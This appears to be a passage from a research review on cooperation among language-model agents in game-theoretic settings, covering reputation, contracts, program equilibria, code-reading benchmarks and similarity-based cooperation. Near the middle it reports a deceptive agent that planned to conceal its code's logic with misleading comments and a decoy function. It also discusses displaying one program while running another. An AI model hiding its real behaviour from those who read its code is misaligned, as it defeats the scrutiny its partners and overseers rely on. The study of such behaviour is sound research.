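The results varied by game. Contracts beat mediation overall mainly because of the public goods game, and the two were nearly equal in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Repetition did better than either in the trust game. Reputation brought no improvement in the Traveler's Dilemma.

Comparing mechanisms within one game is safer than comparing scores across games, because the score does not measure the same thing in every game. In the public goods game, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the score equals the cooperation rate. In the Traveler's Dilemma, the lower of the two numbers determines the players' combined payoff, so one player who names 2 brings the score for that match down to 0. In the trust game, the combined payoff is 20 points whenever the first player invests, so the match gets the full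 score even if the second player keeps everything. A score of 0.89 in that game shows how often the first player invested.

### What the gap is evidence about

Contracts scored 0.80 and Reputation+ 0.23, although both can sustain full cooperation under Theorem 1. These scores are consistent with the theorem, which establishes only that a cooperative equilibrium exists. The low scores are evidence against a further assumption that people easily make without noticing, that capable agents will find the cooperative equilibrium and expect each other to play it. Tewolde and colleagues expected some differences between mechanisms but were surprised by the size of the gap, partly because simple strategies are enough to sustain cooperation under all four.

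The public goods game shows most clearly how much the theory leaves out. It has the same threshold as the Prisoner's Dilemma, yet repetition produced a score of only 0.33, compared with 0.77 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. One difference is that each player in the public goods game has two partners. If each partner independently has a 60 per cent chance of being a conditional cooperator, the chance that both are is only 36 per cent. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B also often defected in the first round of this game, before any partner had defected.

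In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89 per cent of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The share was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games, because some of the language models tended to propose mediators that didn't work. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B also often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. The last step was easier with contracts, because once all the agents had signed a good one, each earned more by cooperating and didn't have to predict what the others would do.

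The experimenters' software also carried out every contract and every mediator's plan, whereas under repetition agents had to do the punishing themselves. Contracts therefore got their higher scores with free and perfect enforcement. In a real market, someone would have to pay for enforcement, and the comparison with repetition might come out differently.

Reputation is harder to judge because the experiment departs furthest from the proof. The good-and-bad strategy needs an unlimited record, but agents saw only three rounds. Reputation+ also scored lower than Reputation−, even though the theorem gives it more support. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the language models handle the extra information badly, at least in the form the experiment used. Most of the difference comes from the trust game, and it is small in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

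The agents' behaviour under reputation shows why cooperation stayed low. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history yet, so an agent had little reason to build a good record. They did punish bad records, defecting 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had just defected. Tewolde and colleagues also used GPT-5.2 to classify the agents' written reasoning. It classified 58 per cent of the decisions under reputation as showing uncertainty about the other players, far more than under any other mechanism. Such uncertainty would make an agent cautious even if it understood the cooperative equilibrium.

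Some language models keep cooperating when their partners change. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) told agents that they would face a different opponent across rounds. Several openly available language models cooperated more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 28.5 per cent among people in that setting. But the agents' opponents had no memory, so a good record could not benefit an agent, and defection gave a higher payoff in every round. The high rates therefore show a willingness to cooperate without any return, rather than cooperation sustained by reputation. If a benchmark reported only the cooperation rate, these agents would look better at sustaining cooperation through reputation than the agents in *CoopEval*.

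The low averages also depend on the mix of agents. In the simulated selection mentioned earlier, repetition, mediation and contracts all ended close to 1, but this doesn't show that agents meeting for the first time will coordinate.

### Changing the continuation probability

When a game has many equilibria, it is hard to predict how much agents will cooperate. It is easier to predict the direction in which cooperation should move if δ falls, making the game likely to end sooner. The predicted response is the change in behaviour that a formal model implies when one of its parameters changes. Here, cooperation should fall, or at least not rise. Rossetti and Hilbe found in their review of laboratory experiments that people behave this way.

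Tewolde and colleagues tried three values of δ in the Prisoner's Dilemma. On the same scale from 0 to 1, the average scores were:

| | δ = 0.7 | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Repetition** | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| **Reputation−** | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| **Reputation+** | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.41 |

They concluded that repetition is insensitive to δ and that reputation, contrary to expectation, works better when δ is lower. But only Reputation− shows a steady trend, since Reputation+ scored lowest at the middle value. Even the Reputation− trend may partly reflect how they computed the scores. All games ran for 15 rounds, and δ determined how much each round counted. The first three rounds carry about two-thirds of the weight at δ = 0.7 and about one-third at δ = 0.9. If cooperation starts high and then declines, the same moves score higher at δ = 0.7. Such a decline is plausible here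 because agents treated partners without a history better than partners who had just cooperated. Cooperation rates for each round would show whether behaviour changed with δ.

The result for repetition may be flat because all three values of δ lie above the threshold of 1/2. An agent that is sure its partner plays grim trigger should cooperate at each value, but an agent that ignores δ and cooperates out of habit would do the same, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

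By the calculation given earlier, an agent that is unsure of its partner should be at least 43 per cent confident that the partner is grim before it cooperates at δ = 0.7, but 11 per cent is enough at δ = 0.9. If many agents had confidence between these figures and reasoned this way, cooperation should have risen with δ. The flat scores are some evidence against that, though with three runs per combination only a large rise would have stood out.

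An experimenter has to lower δ below the threshold to distinguish calculation from habit. Tewolde and colleagues mention two earlier studies that found similar insensitivity in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but neither study lowered δ below the threshold.

They cite Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, for the finding that the number of past rounds shown to the agent matters little. The study had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play games of 100 rounds against opponents who cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Nothing the agent did could influence such an opponent, so constant defection would have earned the most. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 nevertheless forgave opponents who defected less than 30 per cent of the time, while Llama 3 was uncooperative unless its opponent always cooperated. These models are old now, but Fontana and colleagues took a precaution that is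 still useful, which was to quiz the agents about the rules and the history of the game. The agents answered most types of question correctly 80 to 100 per cent of the time. A similar quiz about δ would help to show whether an agent that doesn't respond to it has overlooked it or has taken it into account and cooperated anyway.

The other study, *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026), asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round, and 50 times after each of the four possible outcomes of a previous round. The answers describe a strategy rather than one run of moves, so one can calculate how it would do against any opponent. The prompt gave the chance that the game would end after each round as 1, 10, 20 or 50 per cent, which corresponds to a δ of 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 or 0.5. With the study's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and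 0, the threshold is 1/2, exactly the lowest δ tested. At that δ, two grim players would be indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so theory doesn't require them to change their behaviour.

"Insensitive" describes two of the five language models. At every value, Llama 3.3 played grim and Claude Sonnet 4 defected only after being exploited. Two others moved in the predicted direction as the game became shorter. Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated less in the first round and after mutual cooperation, and GPT-5 cooperated less after exploiting its partner and after mutual defection. GPT-4o changed, but not steadily in one direction.

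A model could respond sensibly to δ without playing an equilibrium. Llama's unchanging strategy was an equilibrium at all four values of δ. Gemini and GPT-5 adapted in the expected direction, but their strategies weren't equilibria at any of the four. Claude's strategy wasn't one either. A constant defector playing against it alternates between 5 points and 1, starting with 5. That averages 3 a round, the same as mutual cooperation, but because the 5 comes first, defection is better if the game might end. Claude's strategies still won 12 of 15 tournaments that Pal and colleagues ran between the five language models' strategies. A strategy that a constant defector could exploit can still do well in a field without one.

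The same study also varied the payoffs, which changes the threshold rather than δ. Mutual cooperation gave each player 10 points, and switching to defection gained a player x points whatever the partner did. The threshold is x/10, so it rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 10. GPT-5 cooperated less as x grew and came close to constant defection at the highest values. Gemini moved to a version of grim that opens with a defection. Claude kept its usual strategy until x reached 10, where cooperation no longer benefits anyone. The models were told only that the game would last "several rounds", so one can check whether they changed in the right direction but not whether they changed at the right value of x.

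### Below the threshold

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, did go well below the threshold. They ran tournaments with 24 players, which at the start included two copies each of ten hand-written strategies, such as tit-for-tat and grim. The other four were two copies each of GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The payoffs were again 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the prompt told the language models to maximise their total score and gave them the chance that the match would end after each round. These were their cooperation rates:

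| | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.75 | δ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 85% | 77% | 2% |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 88% | 87% | 96% |

Gemini behaved as the theory predicts. It cooperated a little less at 0.75 and almost never at 0.25, where mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. Contrary to the theory, GPT-4o-mini cooperated more at 0.25.

This evidence is open to two obvious objections. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, and the language models met different opponents in different conditions, because successful strategies gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them between the five phases of each tournament. In the shortest games, the last phase contained only copies of Gemini and of a tit-for-tat variant that opens by defecting. Gemini's low rate could in principle be a reaction to hostile opponents rather than an effect of δ.

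This is unlikely because the matches were so short. At δ = 0.25 a match lasts 1.33 rounds on average, so about three-quarters of all moves are opening moves. On its opening move, an agent had an empty history and no memory of earlier matches, so it couldn't have been reacting to anyone. For its overall cooperation rate to be 2 per cent, Gemini must have defected on about 97 per cent or more of its opening moves. The most plausible reason for these defections is the stated chance that the match would end, which Gemini often mentioned in its written explanations in the tournaments.

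The short matches also make GPT-4o-mini's result seem less strange. An agent that opens with cooperation and retaliates later will have a higher cooperation rate in short matches because it has fewer occasions to retaliate. GPT-4o-mini's rise from 87 to 96 per cent therefore need not mean that it became more generous. But it clearly kept opening with cooperation even when there was little prospect of further rounds.

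A stronger test would keep the opponents fixed and use several values of δ on each side of the threshold. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) used fixed opponents, having every language model play against the same 13 hand-written strategies. Comparing opening moves against such opponents would show how agents respond to δ, without the effects of retaliation or selection.

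A known last round also tests behavior below the threshold, because the chance of another round is then zero. Pal and colleagues told their five language models that they would play each other for exactly ten rounds. Four of them cooperated in every round, including the last, where defection earns more whatever the partner does. GPT-5 defected only in the last round. The textbook argument that cooperation should unravel from the last round back to the first implies that GPT-5 failed to think far enough ahead, but the argument assumes partners who also expect defection. GPT-5's partners cooperated through the first nine rounds, and if they would have retaliated against an earlier defection, GPT-5 could hardly have done better.

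## Cooperation through readable source code and through similarity

Repetition gives players a reason to cooperate only if another round is likely enough. Software agents may have a reason to cooperate even in a game played once, because a program can read another's source code before it moves. Mediators and contracts also let players commit in a single game, but someone has to carry out the mediator's plan or collect the payments, whereas readable code itself serves as the commitment.

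### Programs that read programs

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz worked out this idea in 2004. Each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. The program takes the other player's source code as input and returns either "cooperate" or "defect". A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same.

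The simplest cooperative program compares the other program's code with its own, character by character. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. Suppose both players submit this program in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the start of the report. Both programs find a match and cooperate, so each player gets 2 points. If one player switches to a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets 1 point by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game is played only once.

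This is consistent with the argument that defection is dominant, which compares two actions while holding the other player's action fixed. In the program game, the other player's action depends on your code, so switching to a defecting program also changes what the other player does.

Even when programs can read each other's source code, two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that a version of the folk theorem holds in this setting, meaning that programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what they could secure alone. Readable code, like repetition, therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

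Requiring identical code is also brittle. An extra space or a renamed variable makes the programs different, and both then defect. Two programmers who had the same idea independently would almost never write exactly the same text, so they would have to agree on the text beforehand.

### Proofs about the other program

A program can avoid this problem by checking what the other program will do, regardless of how that program is written. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DupocBot searches for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

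No agent can exploit DupocBot if its proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. DupocBot cooperates only after proving that its partner will cooperate, so whenever DupocBot cooperates, its partner does too.

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other. This is harder to see because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other cooperates, which depends on what the other can prove about it. Both searches for a proof succeed because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Here, P is the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy.

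1. If P has a short enough proof, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, which makes P true.
2. The formal system can carry out the reasoning in step 1, so it can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P.
4. Both copies find this proof and cooperate.

Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs. The argument for DupocBot uses a later version with a limit, and it works only if the limit is high enough.

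### Simulating the other program

Another way to find out what a program will do is to run it. But if each program begins by simulating the other, every simulation contains another simulation, and neither program ever makes a move. In 2019, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld described a program that avoids this by cooperating outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move.

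When two such programs meet, they start a chain of simulations, and each run has probability ε of being the last. The chain takes 1/ε runs on average, or 20 if ε is 0.05. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that simulated it copies that move, and so on back to the start. The two programs therefore always cooperate, even if their code differs.

The probability ε must be above zero, or the chain never ends, and at most one half, or a player would gain by switching to a program that always defects. Such a program gets 3 points with probability ε and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1 + 2ε, while the simulating program gets 2. At ε = 0.05 the defector averages only 1.1 points. Unlike DupocBot, the simulating program sometimes cooperates with a defector. It also relies on the other program behaving in the simulation as it does in the actual game.

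### When the code is hidden or the computer is slow

These results assume that each player sees the other's exact code, that the code shown is the code that runs, and that the programs have enough computing power. The computation needed ranges from very little for comparing text to a great deal for searching for proofs.

Duclaux and colleagues studied what happens with limited resources by specifying a proof system in full and checking their results in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean code. Lean checks every step of the proofs, so readers do not have to trust the language models, but they still have to confirm that the basic definitions mean what they should.

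Duclaux and colleagues prove that two copies of DupocBot cooperate whenever the limit on proof length is above some threshold, but their proof doesn't give the threshold's value. With a very low limit, both copies defect, because in this system a proof is at least as long as the statement it proves. The search would be impractical even if the threshold were known, and the researchers established how the programs behave by proof instead of by running them.

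Their most surprising results concern CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its partner will defect. Two copies of CupodBot defect against each other when the limit on proof length is high enough, even though CupodBot sounds more generous than DupocBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code produces CupodBot, and the same swap turns any proof into another proof of equal length. Since two DupocBots cooperate, two CupodBots must defect.

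By the same symmetry, DupocBot and CupodBot must choose opposite actions when they meet. No program can exploit DupocBot, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates. Earlier researchers had left this outcome as an open problem. For 9 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, the outcome is still unsettled because it depends on whether one program can prove in time that another's search will fail.

Players may also see only part of each other's code, or only some evidence about it. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always switch to a program that acts differently without changing what the partner observes, and neither picks a program at random, they can sustain only the equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. The partner's action depends only on what the partner observes, so a player who secretly switches to defection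 gains a point.

The same reasoning applies if players can show one program and run another, because the partner sees only the displayed program and cannot detect a switch. Players therefore need someone they both trust to run the submitted code, or another way to verify that it is the code being run, which makes readable code more like a contract than it first appears.

Testing a program without reading it has a similar weakness. If a player can only see how the other program behaves on a set of test cases, that program can cooperate on all of them and defect everywhere else. Tests deter defection only if the program can't tell them apart from the actual game.

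Duclaux and colleagues computed examples of partial transparency with eight simple programs. Each program received a signal that removed part of its uncertainty about which program it faced, and it cooperated if it was confident enough that it faced one it was meant to cooperate with. When programs required 80 per cent confidence, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome if the signal removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty, but full cooperation became possible at 48 per cent. When they required 50 per cent confidence, the signal had to remove only 14 per cent of the uncertainty if it was about behaviour, and 7 per cent if it was about the text of the code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

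These are model-derived claims about eight programs, in a game where a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 3. Other programs or payoffs could change the thresholds a lot. The theorem about undetectable switches is more useful in practice because it doesn't depend on the choice of programs.

### Can language models read strategic code?

No procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will cooperate. Lin and colleagues suggest using language models to predict this approximately from the code. This approach gives up certainty but can handle differences in wording, and how well it works depends on how often the predictions are correct.

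Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, measured this with a benchmark called SPARC. It contains 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that people had written in the programming language Python. The language model has to predict whether a strategy will cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner who always cooperates. To prevent it from relying on names such as "tit-for-tat", they removed the comments and masked the class names in one version, and in another they replaced nearly all the names with random strings. These are some of the accuracy scores:

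| | Original code | Class names masked | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| **DeepSeek-V3, reasoning in writing first** | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| **GPT-4.1, reasoning in writing first** | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| **Mistral Small, reasoning in writing first** | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| **Mistral Small, answering at once** | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

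The best language models scored only a few points lower without the names, so they must have followed much of the code's logic. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

Whether 88 per cent is impressive depends on how many of the strategies cooperate throughout. If 70 per cent did, answering "yes" every time would score 70 per cent. The language models were also less accurate on the 85 strategies that involve chance, but some of those questions have no definite answer. For example, a strategy with a 5 per cent chance of defecting in each round will complete ten rounds without defecting about 60 per cent of the time.

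Reading a partner's program can support cooperation even if the reader sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose your partner uses a language model to read your program and cooperates only if the model judges it to be cooperative. If this judgement is correct with probability a, a cooperative program earns 2a points on average, and a defecting program earns 3 − 2a. Cooperating is at least as good if a is 75 per cent or more, and the best scores on SPARC are above that. But the SPARC strategies weren't written to mislead a language model, whereas a player who wants to exploit a partner has an incentive to write misleading code.

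SPARC's task is also easier than the one a player would face. Grim, tit-for-tat and a program that always cooperates all count as cooperative, although a player could safely exploit only the last. None of these strategies reads its partner's code, so the benchmark doesn't test the circular reasoning that makes DupocBot interesting.

### Programs that language models wrote

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had Kimi K2, a language model from Moonshot AI, write programs to play against each other. Every program received its partner's current code as an input. After each match, each agent could read the code its partner had just used and write a new program. Each pairing of agents played ten series of ten matches.

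One game was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In the other, the Coin Game, two players move around a small grid collecting coins. A player earns 1 point for each coin they collect, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Some agents had instructions to maximise their score as cooperatively as possible, others simply to maximise it, and others to deceive their partner wherever that would help.

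The instructions affected the programs. A second language model, GPT-4o, classified most of the cooperative agents' changes as defences against what the partner had done. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their partners more often and were the only ones to use feints regularly. GPT-4o's input also included the agents' written plans, so its labels partly reflect what the agents intended. The deceptive agents did not score much higher than their opponents.

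In one Coin Game, a deceptive agent noticed that its opponent always followed a simple rule for chasing coins. It planned a program that would predict the opponent's next step and choose the best reply. It also planned to hide the prediction with comments and to add a decoy function that looked like a simple rule but never determined a move. The finished program made the predictions but contained neither the decoy nor the comments, so an attentive reader could have seen what it was doing.

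In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over the series and settled on variants of tit-for-tat. Programs in both games analysed their partner's code much less after the first match. The agents had learned from earlier matches how their partners played, so their programs no longer needed to read code during play.

This experiment doesn't show whether language model agents cooperate for the reason the theorems describe. Each match lasted ten rounds and each series had ten matches, so agents could reward cooperation and punish defection without reading any code. The experiment mainly measures how well a language model writes strategies and adapts them to a known opponent. A better test would use a one-round game, let each agent submit one program, and compare how much agents cooperate when their partner's code is visible and when it is hidden.

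Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which of the three sets of instructions would spread in a population, and described the results as approximate program equilibria. In a program equilibrium, no player could do better by switching to any other program, and comparing only three kinds of agent can't establish that.

A smaller experiment came closer to the original idea of matching code. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the two programs in each pair independently, with instructions to cooperate if the partner's code looked similar, even if not identical. Over ten games of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of their moves. After rounds in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. This shows that two programs can cooperate without their authors agreeing on the text. But the instructions also recommended starting cooperatively and suggested tit-for-tat as a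 fallback. Two tit-for-tat programs would have kept cooperating in all 306 cases without comparing any code.

### Expecting to choose alike

Agents may also be similar without reading each other's code, since many run on the same few language models. They may act alike even in open-ended tasks where nobody has told them that they are similar. If an agent were certain that its partner would make the same choice, the only possible outcomes would be mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation is worth one point more. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

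Philosophers disagree about whether similarity is a sound reason to cooperate. Evidential decision theorists treat your choice as evidence of what your partner will do, so they recommend cooperating. Causal decision theorists object that your choice has no effect on your partner's, so defection is still dominant. This dispute doesn't arise with readable code, because your choice of program does affect what your partner's program does.

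In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) formalize the evidential argument. A player considering a change of strategy assumes that its partner will make the same change with probability b and otherwise stay put. If both are cooperating, a player that switches to defection expects 1 point if its partner also switches and 3 if not, for an average of 3 − 2b. This is no better than the 2 points from cooperating if b is at least one half. If both are defecting, a player that switches to cooperation expects an average of 2b points, which is more than the 1 point from defecting if b is above one half. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium in this sense when b is above one half.

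For these payoffs, the formula (T − R)/(T − P) gives both this threshold and the one for the continuation probability in a repeated game. In both cases, a defector gains one point if the partner cooperates and loses one if the partner defects too. At b = 0, the formal model reduces to ordinary equilibrium. In some games, no equilibrium of the new kind exists for values of b between 0 and 1. Kundu and colleagues offer the model as a description of how language models behave, and leave open whether a rational agent should reason this way.

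### Telling language models how similar their partner is

To test the description, Kundu and colleagues had nine language models play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here. They instructed each model to maximise its own points and told it that "the other agent's decision-making is X% similar to yours". X ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, and each model made every decision ten times. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time.

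| Language models | Cooperation as the stated score rises |
|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5** | None at 0%, full cooperation from somewhere between 60% and 80% onwards |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | Peaks at 70% cooperation when the score is 80%, then falls back to none |
| **GPT-5.4 mini** | None at any score |
| **GPT-4o** | Mixed at every score, rising slowly |

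Six of the nine language models moved in the direction that the formal model predicts, though most reached full cooperation somewhat above the threshold of 50 per cent. One possible reason is that "60% similar" doesn't specify what the partner does the other 40 per cent of the time. If it defects whatever you do, the threshold is 50 per cent. If it does the opposite of what you do, cooperating at similarity b earns 2b and defecting earns 3 − 2b, so the threshold is 75 per cent. In their written reasoning, the language models usually assumed that the partner would otherwise defect, but a few assumed that it would do the opposite.

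Claude Haiku responded to the same sentence in different ways. At a score of 80 per cent, it sometimes calculated that cooperating would earn 1.6 points and defecting 1.4, and cooperated. At other times it reasoned that defection is dominant and a similar partner would notice this too, so both should defect. GPT-5.4 mini used the second argument even at 100 per cent, so an agent can accept that its partner thinks exactly as it does and still conclude that both will defect.

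Altruism does not seem to explain the cooperation. Another language model classified the agents' written reasoning as consistently aimed at their own payoff and rarely at the joint one. Arguments like Hofstadter's became more common as the score rose, reaching 96 per cent of the reasoning in some cases. Written reasoning does not always reflect what produced a choice, but here the effects of changing the payoffs support it.

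### Payoffs, reasoning effort and framing

For these checks, Kundu and colleagues used five of the nine models: Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemma 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini.

Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 leaves the predicted threshold at 50 per cent, and it made little difference to what the agents did. Kundu and colleagues also made cooperation more valuable to the partner, by adding 3 or 7 points to what a player gets if the other cooperates. This lowered the predicted threshold to about 20 and 10 per cent respectively, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then almost always cooperated once the score reached somewhere between 10 and 30 per cent. This predicted shift is the best evidence in the study that these agents weigh the score against the payoffs. If they simply cooperated whenever they saw a high number, they would have started cooperating at the same score as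 before.

Gemini also followed the formal model more closely when it reasoned more. At a high reasoning setting, it defected at scores below 50 per cent and cooperated at scores above that, exactly as predicted. With less reasoning, it switched from defection to cooperation more gradually as scores rose.

The results were less stable when the partner was described by how different it was instead of how similar. This rewording should not change the payoffs, since an agent that is 80 per cent similar is 20 per cent different. Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini behaved much as before, and DeepSeek cooperated slightly less. But Gemma now cooperated only when the stated difference was zero, and Claude Haiku always defected.

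Adding a third player also reduced cooperation. In the public goods game, only Gemini still cooperated at high rates, at scores of 60 per cent or more. DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42 per cent of the time, and Claude Haiku stopped cooperating altogether. In Kundu and colleagues' formal model, the threshold for cooperating is still 50 per cent, because each contribution is worth half a point to you whether or not the third player contributes. Their point that two partners are less likely to both follow your lead than a single partner is therefore doesn't explain the drop. The language models seem to have found the larger game harder, or to have treated it as one in which everyone must cooperate for anyone to benefit.

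### Similarity, or a sentence about it

An agent that plays a single round and knows only a stated score about its partner can respond only to that score, but it can still judge whether the score is informative. Kundu and colleagues therefore told the agents where the score supposedly came from, naming one of ten sources. Some were relevant, such as earlier choices in the same kind of dilemma. Others included questions about everyday interests, and two sources, die rolls and coin tosses, were random.

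The source of the similarity score made little difference. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised that similarity in random numbers does not predict a partner's choice, and even they cooperated in about 25 and 67 per cent of cases respectively when the score was 100 per cent. Gemini and Claude Haiku cooperated based on random noise. In the main experiment, Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated to some extent when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. An agent can therefore weigh a score correctly against the payoffs without considering whether the score is relevant.

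Next, Kundu and colleagues replaced the invented scores with measured ones. They gave the five language models 150 questions from each of four benchmarks, and mostly used the share of matching answers as the score. They also had the language models rate their own similarity to each other after seeing the other's answers and reasoning. The agents then played the dilemma knowing only the resulting score. These were the average payoffs, where 1 point means that everyone defected and 2 that everyone cooperated:

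| Source of the score | Measured agreement | Agents' own ratings |
|---|---|---|
| **Moral choices** | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| **Personality questions** | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| **Questions about decision theory** | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| **Expert-level exam questions** | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The exam questions produced the largest gap. The language models' answers often differed, so the measured similarity scores were low and almost all agents defected. When the models judged similarity themselves, they still rated each other as similar and often cooperated. Agreement on exam questions may be a poor guide to decisions in a dilemma, so the measured scores are not necessarily more accurate than the models' own ratings. But those ratings depended more on which model was judging than on which one it judged, so they are unreliable evidence about a partner.

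Kundu and colleagues rank similarity scores based on moral choices or personality second among the mechanisms tested, after contracts and just ahead of mediation. The scores recover about 72 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation. However, the ranking appears to compare a result from the Prisoner's Dilemma with averages over all four games in *CoopEval*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma alone, contracts, mediation and repetition all did better than 72 per cent, which would put similarity fourth, well ahead of reputation. Neither ranking is firm, because the two studies also used different language models.

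A high average can also hide exploitation. With these payoffs, the average payoff is 1 plus the cooperation rate. If GPT-5.4 mini always defects, as it did at every score in the main experiment, and the other four always cooperate, the average is 1.8. GPT-5.4 mini would then get 3 points from each of the others, and they would get nothing from playing against it, because the similarity scores would have led them to cooperate with a model that always defects. The best result in the study was also 1.80, and it came from ratings based only on the written explanations for answers to the personality questions.

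## Simulated evolution of cooperative agents

People may stop using an agent that others keep exploiting. Researchers simulate this by letting agents, or strategies the agents have written, play one another and recording the average payoffs in a table. They then apply a rule that gives higher earners a growing share of a population. The payoffs are measured, but the rule is an assumption about how people or companies replace their agents.

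### From a payoff table to a population

The most common rule is replicator dynamics. Let xᵢ be the share of the population that uses strategy i, fᵢ the average payoff of that strategy against the current population, and f̄ the average payoff of everyone. The share then changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

A strategy that earns more than average spreads, and one that earns less shrinks.

Suppose the population contains only tit-for-tat and constant defection, with the payoffs used throughout and δ = 0.8, so that a match lasts five rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players get 2 points in every round. Against a defector, tit-for-tat gets nothing in the first round and 1 point in each of the four further rounds expected. The row player's expected totals are:

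| | Against tit-for-tat | Against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 10 | 4 |
| **Constant defection** | 7 | 5 |

If a share x of the population plays tit-for-tat, a tit-for-tat player's average payoff is 4 + 6x and a defector's is 5 + 2x. The difference is 4x − 1, so the replicator equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4x − 1). Tit-for-tat therefore spreads only if it starts above a quarter of the population. It takes over if it starts at 30 per cent and dies out if it starts at 20 per cent.

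At δ = 0.6 a match lasts 2.5 rounds on average, and the four totals fall to 5, 1.5, 4.5 and 2.5. The difference is now 1.5x − 1, so tit-for-tat needs more than two-thirds of the population. The general threshold is (1 − δ)/δ. The same formula earlier gave how confident a player must be that its partner plays grim, but here it gives the share of the population that must play a cooperative strategy.

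The payoff table does not determine a strategy's starting share of the population. Researchers often give every strategy an equal share, so the result can depend on which strategies they list. If they list tit-for-tat and one defecting program, tit-for-tat starts with half the population and wins at δ = 0.8. If they instead list tit-for-tat with four defecting programs that differ only in name, it starts with a fifth and dies out.

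A Moran process simulates a small population of fixed size, in which chance has a larger effect. At each step, the simulation picks an agent to copy, favouring those with higher payoffs, and the copy replaces an agent picked at random. The run ends when only one type is left. In a population of 12 at δ = 0.8, two tit-for-tat players are below the tipping point but still take over in about 16 per cent of runs. Six take over in about 61 per cent. If payoffs made no difference, these figures would equal the starting shares, 17 and 50 per cent, so a Moran result is hard to interpret without knowing the starting shares.

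### Selection among six language models

Tewolde and colleagues applied replicator dynamics in discrete steps to the payoffs they had measured in *CoopEval*. The six language models started with equal shares. Each step multiplied a language model's share by e^(0.1f), where f is its current average payoff, and then rescaled the shares to add up to 1. These are the average payoffs before and after 1,000 steps, on the earlier scale from 0 (all defect) to 1 (all cooperate):

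| | Equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediation** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

They left out reputation, where partners change every round and there are no separate match-ups to put in a table.

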